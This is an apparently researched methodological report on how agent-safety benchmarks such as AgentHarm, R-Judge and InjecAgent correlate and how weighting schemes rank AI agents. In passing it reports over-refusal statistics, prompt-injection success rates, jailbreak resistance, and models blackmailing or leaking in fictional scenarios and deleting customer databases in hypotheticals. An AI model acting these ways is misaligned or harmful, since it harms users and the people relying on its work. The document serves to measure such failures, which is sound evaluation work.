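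Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm safety and recognising harmless records correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between caution and accuracy. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, the estimate is uncertain. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, and removing one developer's models moves the estimate to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. A trade-off seen only in an evaluator's own dozen models is therefore a poor basis for choosing weights.

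The other pairs of benchmarks are also weakly correlated, at 0.30 for recognising harmless records and InjecAgent, and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. AgentHarm safety also showed no link with over-refusal of harmless chat requests (−0.01 across 17 models, after adjusting for capability). The conflict in chat between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal may therefore not carry over to agents' tasks, although a test on 17 models could easily miss a moderate conflict.

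If R-Judge is represented by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, the three benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.06 across the 18 models. Removing the dominated models lowers the average to −0.15 across the remaining nine, as McClelland predicted, but this is still far above −0.5, the lowest possible average for three signals.

The top of this ranking is also fairly stable. Amazon's Nova Lite comes first with equal weights on the standardised scores, and it stays first if either InjecAgent or AgentHarm gets 60 percent of the weight and the other two benchmarks get 20 percent each. Giving R-Judge 60 percent puts DeepSeek-V3 first instead. Nova Lite does well on all three benchmarks, which would not be possible if there were a severe trade-off between them.

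How a benchmark computes its score can matter as much as what it tests. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and a fraction π of its verdicts are right, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With π at 0.527, its F1 is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy gives the model that always answers "unsafe" 0.5, no better than guessing. A composite that includes F1 therefore rewards a tendency to answer "unsafe", and changing F1's weight can't separate that tendency from the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

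### Capability and scoring methods as shared causes

Safety signals can also correlate positively because they track general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), an early study of dozens of models, found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Its title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If every signal in a composite largely tracks capability, the ranking will be stable but will mostly reflect capability.

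Later evidence is more mixed. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, but by an average of only 0.04. More capable models do worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, so capability can create negative as well as positive correlations between safety signals.

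Wang and colleagues found that a safety score's correlation with capability can depend on the metric. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlates at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless correlates at only 0.16. Capability also correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but at only −0.16 when the panel grew to 40. A composite safety score may therefore correlate with capability in one panel of models but not in another.

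A benchmark labeled as a safety test sometimes measures capability. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which one is strong, though the text doesn't say. A model may guess the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In several recent model releases, BBQ was the only reported measure of bias. Giving BBQ more weight in a safety score would partly reward better reasoning.

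Benchmarks may also correlate because they are scored the same way. Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks and found that whether both used a language model as judge predicted a high correlation far better than whether both claimed to measure the same thing. The result held with a different judge, so one judge's quirks are unlikely to explain it. But judges usually grade free-form answers, so the effect may come from the kind of answer rather than the judging.

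The three factors in the item response study may reflect scoring methods as well as behaviour. Of the eight benchmarks, only the two in the contextual-harm factor are scored by matching strings of text. Language models judge all four in the refusal factor, and smaller trained scorers grade the two in the truthfulness factor. The trade-off between refusing and over-refusing looks more secure, since it remained when Desai and colleagues changed the judge, with the average correlation moving from −0.42 to −0.48.

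Agreement between separately built tests of the same behaviour is better evidence. After adjusting for capability, safety scores on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on another set of forbidden requests. Resampling the developers gave a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97, and models from one company graded both tests. Even so, the result suggests that the two tests both measure something more specific than general ability.

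### Suppressor signals

When signals correlate with each other, a signal's best weight can also differ in sign from its own correlation with the criterion. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable unrelated to the criterion can improve a prediction by cancelling out irrelevant variation in another variable. He called such variables suppressors. In a stronger form of the effect, a signal correlates positively with the criterion but its best weight is negative, as with injection resistance among the five invented agents.

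For two standardised signals with validities r₁ and r₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, regression gives the second signal a weight of

(r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

When two signals correlate at ρ and have validities r₁ and r₂, the second signal's standardized regression weight is (r₂ − ρr₁)/(1 − ρ²), which is negative whenever r₂ is smaller than ρr₁. Overlapping benchmarks easily meet that condition. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so if their validities for some measure of later harm were 0.50 and 0.40, ρr₁ would be 0.445 and SORRY-Bench would get a weight of −0.22. Once HarmBench is in the score, SORRY-Bench mostly helps by correcting for what the two share that has nothing to do with harm, so its negative weight doesn't mean that refusing its requests makes a model dangerous.

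The negative weight on SORRY-Bench also adds very little validity. HarmBench alone has a validity of 0.50, the best combination 0.51 and equal weights 0.46. With 50 labelled agents, the standard error of SORRY-Bench's weight would be about 0.28, larger than the weight, so the data could not establish its sign. When two signals overlap this much, an evaluator can safely rule out a negative weight. An evaluator who used one would also have to tell developers that their models lose points for refusing harmful requests.

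Suppression matters much more when useful signals correlate negatively. Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur* explains that the best weights for two negatively correlated predictors can both be positive and larger than the predictors' own correlations with the outcome. Suppose refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones each have a validity of 0.20 and a correlation of −0.72 with each other. An evaluator who checked them one at a time might drop both, but their equally weighted sum has a validity of 0.53. General strictness raises one signal and lowers the other, so it largely cancels out in the sum, leaving the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

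Here the weights matter a great deal. If one signal gets twice the weight of the other, some of the strictness returns and the validity falls from 0.53 to 0.41. If the two signals correlated at 0.72 instead, the same change would lower the validity only from 0.216 to 0.214. Equal weights are ideal in this example because the two validities are equal. With other validities they could be far from ideal, and the error would reduce the validity of the evaluator's score more than it would have for Dawes's admissions committee.

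Negative correlations also make the sum noisier. Suppose random measurement error accounts for a tenth of the variance of each signal. Error then makes up about 6 percent of the variance of their sum if the signals correlate at 0.72, and 36 percent if they correlate at −0.72, because the real differences between models largely cancel out while the errors do not. An evaluator who combines refusal with over-refusal therefore needs many more test requests per model than one who combines two refusal benchmarks, regardless of the weights.

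## What happens when equal, expert and learned weights are compared on AI evaluations?

Researchers have used rubrics to compare weighting schemes directly. A judge model marks several responses to the same prompt against a list of criteria. The researchers then combine the marks using different formulas and count how often each formula puts the responses in the right order. With hundreds or thousands of prompts, they have enough data to learn weights, which they would not have with only a dozen agents. In these studies learned weights usually beat equal ones, typically by one to three percentage points and once by more than six. Weights set by judgement range from slightly worse than equal weights to about four points better. The choice of weights seems to affect rankings of whole models much less than rankings of individual responses.

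### Two sets of expert weights for agent safety

The comparison closest to agent safety does not include learned weights. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use tools safely by scoring their behaviour against a four-part rubric: whether the agent uses suitable tools, whether it gives them safe inputs, whether its final answer is safe, and whether it is helpful. For harmful requests, the weights are 3 for tool use, 0.5 for inputs, 2.5 for the final answer and 0 for helpfulness. For harmless requests, they are 3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for each of the other parts.

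Loye and colleagues call these fixed weights heuristic. They trained each of three models twice, once with the fixed weights and once with weights that a judge model wrote separately for each task. With the fixed weights, the models scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, measured as 100 minus the average risk on four benchmarks. Their scores for competent tool use changed by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

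Both sets are expert weights, one from people and one from a model, and neither uses equal weights. The study also compares models trained on the two scores, so it does not show whether the scores would rank a given group of agents alike. It does suggest that replacing one plausible set of expert weights with another changes little.

Removing a part of the rubric had larger effects. The safety score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by 12.0 points without the part on final answers and by 5.7 without the part on tool use. It rose by 6.2 points without the part on inputs, but competence with tools fell by 3.8. In RiskRubric too, replacing a pillar could matter more than changing its weight.

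### Equal weights that act unequally

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights on a judge's scores rarely give the criteria equal influence. Their judge model answers Yes or No to whether a response meets a criterion. The score D is the logarithm of the probability of Yes minus the logarithm of the probability of No, so a confident judge produces scores far from zero. A criterion's reward gain is the gap between the average scores of responses that truly satisfy it and of those that do not:

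Δ = E[D | satisfied] − E[D | not satisfied]

If a criterion has weight w, satisfying it raises the total by wΔ on average. So when two criteria have the same weight, the one the judge scores more decisively has a larger effect on the total.

On PointRubric, a dataset that records which responses actually satisfy each criterion, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3 when Mistral-7B was the judge. The nominally equal weights therefore behaved like weights with a c of about 0.42. Some of the spread in gains is noise, because each gain comes from a small group of responses.

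Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, using the true labels to rescale each criterion so that unsatisfied responses averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1, but the rankings got worse. The share of prompts for which the total score ranked every response correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent with Mistral-7B as judge, and from 84.9 to 79.1 percent with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. On a second dataset, with 16 criteria per prompt, it fell from 37.0 to 22.0 percent with Qwen3.6-27B.

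Rescaling fails because it also magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose the gain is 20 on one criterion and 2 on another, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 on both. The second criterion hardly affects the raw total. Dividing each score by its gain makes both gains equal to 1, but the second criterion's errors then have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the whole difference between satisfying the first criterion and failing it. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell good responses from bad ones on that criterion, in which case the criterion deserves less weight.

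A response that satisfies more criteria than another should rank higher. Large gains on the criteria that only it satisfies widen its lead, while large gains on the criteria that only the other response satisfies narrow or reverse that lead. With Mistral-7B, the raw scores correctly ordered 99.0 percent of the pairs in which unequal gains widened the lead and 86.4 percent of those in which they narrowed or reversed it.

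Fan and colleagues' own remedy keeps the weights equal and limits extreme scores. For each prompt, they divide all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, find each cluster's median, and move any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This prevents a single criterion from outweighing several others just because the judge was unusually confident about it. Without using any labels, the method raised the share of perfectly ranked prompts by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points across two judges and two datasets.

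### Official weights that are right by definition

PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. Fan and colleagues compared these with equal weights and with weights learned by a small neural network, using two judges and five ways of turning the judge's scores into marks. The table gives the percentage of test prompts ranked entirely correctly.

| Judge | Treatment of scores | Equal | Official | Learned |
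|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Raw scores | 75.82 | 75.82 | **76.20** |
| Mistral-7B | Yes or No only | 30.71 | 32.05 | **32.82** |
| Mistral-7B | Probability of Yes | 74.47 | 74.47 | **75.05** |
| Mistral-7B | Order within the group | 70.63 | 70.25 | **72.17** |
| Mistral-7B | Extremes limited | 80.23 | 79.85 | **81.65** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Raw scores | **81.57** | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes or No only | 56.81 | 58.54 | **62.00** |
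| Qwen3.6-27B | Probability of Yes | 81.38 | 80.42 | **81.96** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Order within the group | 78.69 | **79.08** | **79.08** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Extremes limited | 81.00 | 81.38 | **82.92** |

The official weights beat equal weights in four settings, lost in four and tied in two, with an average gain of 0.14 points. This is a poor result, because the correct ranking in this experiment is based on totals computed with the official weights. If the judge's verdicts were all correct, adding them up with those weights would always reproduce the correct ranking.

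The official weights cannot be wrong about importance, so they fall short because of the judge's errors. A weight of 3 on a criterion triples the judge's errors along with the information in its scores. Experts choosing weights for a safety score could also agree perfectly on how much each behaviour matters and still choose poor weights, because the best weight also depends on how accurately the test measures that behaviour.

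The learned weights can take such errors into account. The network uses the judge's scores and the type of each criterion to give every criterion a positive weight, which can change from prompt to prompt. It has 609 parameters and was trained on 417 labelled prompts, starting from equal weights. On the test prompts, it beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, and by an average of 1.4 points across all ten. It lost in the other setting by 0.19 points, which is one prompt out of roughly 520. But the settings reuse the same prompts and only two judges, so these nine wins are weaker evidence than nine wins in independent tests would be.

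Both official and learned weights gained the most over equal weights when the judge gave only Yes or No. This is probably partly because equal weights produce many ties. With six criteria, an equally weighted count can take only seven values, and a tie counts as an error whenever one response should rank above the other. Unequal weights break ties even if they don't reflect how much each criterion matters. Testing random unequal weights, as Dawes did, would show how much of the gain comes from breaking ties.

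Changing how the scores were treated affected the result much more than changing the weights. With equal weights and Mistral-7B, changing the treatment raised the result from 30.7 to 80.2 percent, while changing the weights never moved the result by more than 2.2 points.

### Weights that follow human preferences

Other studies use people's preferences as the criterion, so the weights can also reflect how much people care about each item. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which equal weights favor the wrong response. One response correctly names Paris as the capital of France. Another gets the answer wrong but satisfies more criteria because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

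The comparison covered equal weights and eight other schemes on six benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of prompts with two responses and a label for the preferred one. All the schemes used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the accuracy of four of the schemes, in percent. A tie earned half credit, which is what breaking it at random would earn on average.

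| Benchmark | Equal | Model assigns numbers | Overlapping criteria count less | Model compares criteria in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | **79.5** |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | **61.2** |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | **78.3** |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | **76.9** |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | **81.8** |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | **76.2** |

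Asking a model to assign weights to all the criteria at once gained only 0.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues' own method, in the last column, gained 2.6. It prompts the model to pick the more important of two criteria, for every pair and in both orders, and discards any answer that changes with the order. Each remaining answer is taken to mean that the preferred criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The method then uses the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons to find the weights that best fit these ratios. If the multiple is 3 and the model picks A over B, A over C and B over C, the weights are 58, 28 and 14 percent.

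These are expert weights with a model as the expert, since no scheme in the table fits its weights to the preference labels. Yang and colleagues chose two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results. But on average over four benchmarks, it beat the best rival with every multiple of 2 or more that they tried. Asking for all the comparisons in a single query removed most of the gain on several benchmarks, and on JudgeBench accuracy fell to 75.8 percent, below equal weights. An evaluator who wants expert weights should therefore probably ask for many small judgements instead of a full set of numbers. Dawes similarly advised letting human experts judge the parts and using a formula to combine them.

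In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each verdict by how certain the judge is, regardless of the criterion's importance. They give the judge six paraphrases of each criterion and check whether the verdict changes. They then use about 2,000 labelled verdicts to convert agreement across paraphrases into a weight, and report consistent gains over equal weights on five preference benchmarks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, a simpler rival formula based on the same paraphrases also gained 0.1 to 1.0 points on four benchmarks and 6.3 on the fifth. This supports the explanation that PointRubric's official weights did badly because a good weight reflects the quality of the measurement as well as the importance of the criterion.

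Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) learned the weights in *EcomWriteBench* from people's choices. Retail workers compared pairs of responses to online-shopping tasks, such as recommending products and answering customers, and the researchers kept the pairs on which the workers were unanimous. Three judge models graded the responses from 0 to 10 on most of the relevant abilities from a list of 37, and code checked the rest. Liang and colleagues first fitted one set of weights for all tasks, then a set for each category of task, with a penalty for departing from the general weights, and a set for each task, with a penalty for departing from its category's weights.

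| Weights | Agreement with people, familiar tasks | Agreement with people, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Learned, one set for all tasks | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Learned for each category | 87.1% | **84.8%** |
| Learned for each task | **89.0%** | – |

On new prompts from familiar tasks, the task-specific weights matched human judgments 6.44 points more often than equal weights did. A single set of learned weights accounts for 2.63 of those points, fitting separate weights for each category adds 1.94, and fitting them for each task adds the other 1.87. The last two figures are slightly inflated because Liang and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the same data on which they report results. The first figure doesn't have this problem, since the single set has no penalty to choose.

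On tasks left out of the fitting, the single set gained 2.05 points over equal weights (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.95). Category weights gained 2.24 points, but their advantage over the single set could be due to chance. About two points is therefore a fairer estimate of what learned weights add where no labels exist. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties, since Liang and colleagues count a tied score as a wrong answer.

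In EcomWriteBench, as with the doctors who studied Hodgkin's disease, narrow grades predicted better than an overall one. When the same three judges gave each response one overall grade, it agreed with people 78.5 percent of the time. The equally weighted average of their narrow grades, with no learned weights, agreed 82.5 percent of the time. Some of that 4.0-point gain may come from the list of abilities, which Liang and colleagues had refined with human feedback. The result gives an evaluator some reason to try a simple average of Petri's relevant narrower grades alongside its "concerning" grade.

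Fitting to human preferences doesn't guarantee an improvement. Liang and colleagues also ran four existing methods that learn from human judgements. Three agreed with people less often than the equal-weight average did, and the fourth reached 86.3 percent agreement. All four built their own features, so the weights alone don't explain the difference.

### Why some studies find a gain and others do not

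Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent benefit from reweighting. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and gave overlapping criteria less weight, using the same method as in Yang and colleagues' table. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses fell from 73.2 to 72.2 percent with one judge and rose from 73.0 to 73.3 percent with another. Arranging the criteria in a tree and averaging branch by branch lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

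These results contradict Yang and colleagues' less directly than they seem to, because Qian and colleagues' baseline did not weight criteria equally. It used a model's ratings of each criterion's importance, from 1 to 5. In Yang and colleagues' tests, two schemes that sort criteria into coarse levels of importance each gained about 1.5 points over equal weights, so Qian and colleagues' baseline may already contain much of the gain that weighting can provide.

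The benefit of removing overlap also varies with the rubrics. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it ranged from 0.9 points on RubricBench, which is also one of Qian and colleagues' sources, to 2.7 points on ResearchQA. Discounting repeated criteria can change which of two responses ranks higher only if one gets more credit from the repetition than the other, so it has no effect on their order when both or neither satisfy the repeated criteria.

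Another difference is what counts as the right answer. Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by how many criteria are satisfied, so learned weights can compensate for the judge's errors but cannot reflect that people care far more about a correct answer than a friendly closing. If the correct ranking comes from human preferences instead, learned weights can do both. They also help more in that case when a rubric mixes essential and trivial items, because the best weights are then very unequal.

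Task-specific weights account for more than half of the gain in EcomWriteBench. People who read product descriptions care about content, while food delivery recommendations must fit a fixed display format, so different abilities get higher learned weights in each task. A composite score that ranks agents usually has one set of weights, or a few sets for different kinds of task, as in AgentCanary, so the two to three points gained from a single learned set are a better guide to the likely benefit of learning weights. Even that gain required far more labelled comparisons than any panel of agents offers, and with few labels sampling error would reduce it.

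Qian and colleagues obtained larger gains by changing the criteria. Their method of writing rubrics scored 3.7 to 7.0 points higher than a rubric that a model wrote in one step on five of six benchmarks, and 0.6 points lower on the sixth. An evaluator with limited time would probably gain more from improving the signals than from adjusting their weights.

### From ranking responses to ranking agents

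Weights that improve judgments of single responses may hardly change how models rank. Liang and colleagues scored 15 model configurations with their learned weights, and also published plain averages for six families of abilities, such as style, safety and fidelity to the input. Averaging the six families equally uses nothing learned from the retail workers' choices, yet it produces nearly the same ranking. The first eight places are identical. MiniMax-M3 drops from ninth to twelfth, the models in thirteenth and fourteenth place swap, and 101 of the 105 pairs of models keep their order.

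The two results are compatible because a model's score averages thousands of responses. On one prompt, a model may write a response with better formatting but worse style than another model's, so the weights decide which response wins. On the next prompt, the advantages may be reversed. Many of these differences cancel out over 3,861 prompts, and the remaining gaps between average scores exist mostly because some models are better than others at nearly everything.

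Lasting differences between agents remain after averaging. Qwen3.8-27B scores best of the 15 on structure and format but second-worst on style. It ranks seventh overall, and a heavy enough weight on either family would change its rank a lot. Such differences may be more common in safety signals than in writing abilities, because strict models refuse more of everything on every test.

The results from RUBAS include such a case. Loye and colleagues trained two versions of GLM-4.7-Flash, one with their rubric and one by having it imitate safe examples. With equal weights on four benchmarks, the average risk was 28.2 percent for the rubric version and 36.8 percent for the imitation version, but the imitation version did better on two of the four. The overall order depends on InjecAgent, where attackers succeeded in 36.0 percent of valid attempts against the imitation version and in none against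 the rubric version. Without InjecAgent, the imitation version would have the slightly lower average, 37.0 percent compared with 37.6 percent. A buyer whose agent never reads untrusted text might therefore reasonably prefer the imitation version, despite its worse published average.

### Checking a ranking under other weights

Some agent benchmarks have no criterion to fit weights to, so their developers check whether other weights change the ranking. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days. Its composite score gives 0.7 to business (the growth in the shop's net assets), 0.2 to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 0.1 to continuity (staying on duty). These weights reflect a judgement about what matters in running a shop. The table compares the published score with one that gives reliability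 more weight.

| Operator | Business | Reliability | Score with 0.7/0.2/0.1 | Score with 0.5/0.4/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
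| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.777 |

The human experts' score in the last column is calculated with the same formula. Among the models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap places under the alternative weights. Ranking the models on business alone gives the same order as the published ranking. Raghuvanshi and colleagues conclude that the ranking is essentially stable.

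The models' scores made this result almost inevitable. Every model scores 1.0 on continuity, so that weight has no effect on their order. Business and reliability scores correlate at 0.90 across the seven models and give opposite orders for only one of the 21 pairs, the pair that swaps. In each of the other 20, one model beats the other on both scores, so no positive weights could reverse their order.

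The comparison with people depends more on the weights. The human experts lead DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.708 to 0.700 on the published score because they score higher on reliability, though they score lower on business. They stay ahead only while the weight on reliability is more than about a sixth of the weight on business. With weights of 0.8 on business and 0.1 on each of the other two measures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lead by 0.676 to 0.674. The human lead is also uncertain because the human figure uses one selected result per task, while each model's figure averages three unselected attempts.

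*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes its weights as a design choice and tests three alternatives. The benchmark scores AI agents on online psychology experiments, giving 0.15 to completing the experiment, 0.35 to accuracy and 0.50 to showing human patterns of behaviour. Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score, so the weight on completion rises to 0.23 and the weight on human patterns to 0.77.

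Trying other positive weights cannot settle whether a high score is good. A psychologist studying how models think may welcome an agent that behaves like a person, but a researcher who pays people to answer online surveys has reason to fear it, because it could pass as a participant. For that researcher, the largest component should lower the score, but any positive weight makes it raise the score.

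None of these comparisons tests weights against incidents that agents later caused. StoreBench offers a modest substitute, because the same seven models also ran the shop for a simulated year. An evaluator could check which weights on the short runs best predict each model's earnings for the year. Seven models is a very small sample, and the long runs used different software to operate them. Still, this test could show that one set of weights predicts earnings better than another, which a stable ranking cannot show.

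## Can a weighted sum hide a rare but severe failure?

Every weighting scheme compared so far adds up the signals, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Decision researchers call this compensation. It is reasonable for exam scores and grades, but it can be dangerous when one signal records small mistakes and another records disasters.

Suppose agent A avoids minor violations, such as opening a file it had no need to read, in 99 percent of tasks. It also avoids destructive actions, such as deleting a customer's database, in 99 percent. Agent B avoids minor violations in 93 percent of tasks and destructive actions in all of them. A plain average ranks A first, with 99 to B's 96.5. But if a minor violation does 1 unit of harm and a destructive action does 100, A's expected harm per task is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.01, about 14 times B's 0.07.

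OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that the weights in a sum set how much of one signal offsets another, and don't measure importance. With equal weights, one percentage point of minor violations counts as much as one point of destructive actions. A does six points better than B on minor violations and one point worse on destructive actions, so B ranks first only if destructive actions get more than six times the weight of minor violations. The true ratio is 100, but an evaluator who guessed 10 would get the same order.

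Standardising may or may not fix the ranking. It divides each signal by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to signals on which agents hardly differ. If the standard deviations across a larger panel were 3 points for minor violations and 0.3 for destructive actions, B would come first, but if the second were 1, A would. The standard deviation depends on which agents are in the panel, not on how much damage a failure causes.

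In 1978 Remus and Jenicke objected that Dawes had ignored how harmful different mistakes are when he judged formulas by their correlation with the outcome. Dawes replied that they hadn't proposed any estimates of that harm themselves. Safety evaluators can estimate it, at least roughly, and in this example accounting for it reverses the ranking.

### Learning from frequent mild failures

Learned weights can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 12 agents each do 1,000 tasks, with minor violations in 4 percent of them and destructive actions in 0.1 percent. The evaluator will see about 480 minor violations and 12 destructive actions. If the weights are fitted to predict the total number of incidents, destructive actions make up 2.4 percent of that total, and regression will produce weights that predict minor violations.

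Counting each destructive action as 100 incidents makes the criterion more relevant but also much noisier. Each agent would have one destructive action on average, with a standard deviation of 1 from chance alone. That is equivalent to 100 incidents, compared with about 6 from chance variation in minor violations. Even if all 12 agents were equally risky, more than a third would probably have no destructive actions. The signals could then explain little of the variation in the criterion, and the evaluator would need far more than 12 agents before fitted weights beat equal ones. Setting the weight on destructive actions by hand makes more sense.

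### What a clean record proves

B may also have a true rate of destructive actions above zero, even though it took none in the test. If an agent fails at a true rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n tasks with no failures, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula for samples above 30, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

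After 100 clean tasks, B's rate of destructive actions could still be as high as 3 percent, which would make its expected harm 3.07, three times A's. It would take about 320 clean tasks to rule out that B is as harmful as A. AgentCanary has 55 tasks with ambiguous instructions and no attacker, so an agent that passed all of them could still fail a little over 5 percent of such tasks. These bounds assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's real work and are independent of each other, so running one task ten times is weaker evidence than running ten different tasks.

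Evaluators can misuse the upper bound by treating it as an estimate. Suppose A took one destructive action in 100 tasks and B took none. Comparing A's observed rate of 1 percent with B's upper bound of 3 percent makes B look worse, but A's upper bound is 4.7 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this. It also warns against combining several bounds, because the result is even more pessimistic than each bound alone. If an agent passes n tests for each of ten kinds of disaster, adding the ten bounds gives 30/n, but the data limit the total rate to about 3/n.

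A Bayesian estimate avoids these problems but requires a prior, an assumption about the rate before testing. Under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, two common choices meant to express ignorance, B's estimated destructive rate after 100 clean tasks is 0.98 and 0.50 percent, respectively. B's expected harm is then 1.05 under the uniform prior, slightly worse than A's, or 0.57 under the Jeffreys prior, much better than A's. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on whatever real information exists. For an AI agent, that could be the record of the previous version, although a new version may fail in new ways.

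### Rules that limit compensation

The OECD's handbook compares two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. A sum with equal weights gives both the same score. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. The minimum scores each country only on its worst indicator. A veto rejects any option that falls below a threshold on a chosen signal, then averages the scores of each remaining option. The table applies these rules to the two agents.

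| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99.0 | 96.5 | A |
| Destructive actions weighted 4 to 1 | 99.0 | 98.6 | A |
| Destructive actions weighted 100 to 1 | 99.0 | 99.9 | **B** |
| Geometric mean | 99.0 | 96.4 | A |
| Minimum | 99.0 | 93.0 | A |
| Veto above 0.1 percent destructive actions, then equal weights | Rejected | 96.5 | **B** |

The geometric mean and the minimum choose the more harmful agent because they penalise low percentages, and A's 99 percent for avoiding destructive actions isn't low. B's lowest score is for minor violations, so the minimum scores B only on its least serious fault. These rules would work better if the evaluator first divided each failure rate by the highest rate it could tolerate. With limits of 10 percent for minor violations and 0.1 percent for destructive actions, A's worst rate is ten times its limit and B's is 0.7 times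 its limit. But the limits then act as severity weights, and someone has to choose them.

Severity weights can also be too mild. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as 1 minus the chance of a violation times the average severity of violations, with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If A's two kinds of violation never occur in the same task, A scores 0.9875 and B scores 0.9825. A ranks first because a high-severity violation counts only 4 times as much as a low-severity one, and it would have to count more than 6 times as much to put B first. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability average because an average hides rare catastrophes, and it treats any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

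Several benchmarks multiply the score by a safety factor instead. *GroundEval* (2026), which scores agents without a judge model, multiplies an agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is its rate of rule violations. An agent that breaks the rules half the time keeps a quarter of its score, so accurate answers can't make up for frequent violations. But rare violations barely lower the score. If v were only the rate of destructive actions and the minor-violation signal were the score, A would get 99 × 0.98, or 97, and still beat B's 93. The exponent would have to be 7 to put B first. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so exponents act as weights.

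High scores can also offset low ones within a safety score that multiplies task performance. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) multiplies task performance by an average of the agent's scores for respecting limits on tools, resources and information. An agent that scored 1 on tools, 1 on resources and 0.7 on information would keep 90 percent of its task score, however serious its information leaks were.

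*SkillTester* (2026), which tests add-ons for agents, averages the pass rates for three groups of security checks without weighting them by severity. It labels an average of 100 "Pass", anything from 80 up to 100 "Caution" and anything lower "Risky". Any failed check therefore rules out "Pass", but an add-on could fail 60 percent of the checks on sensitive data, pass everything else and still average 80. It would get the same "Caution" label as an add-on that failed a single check.

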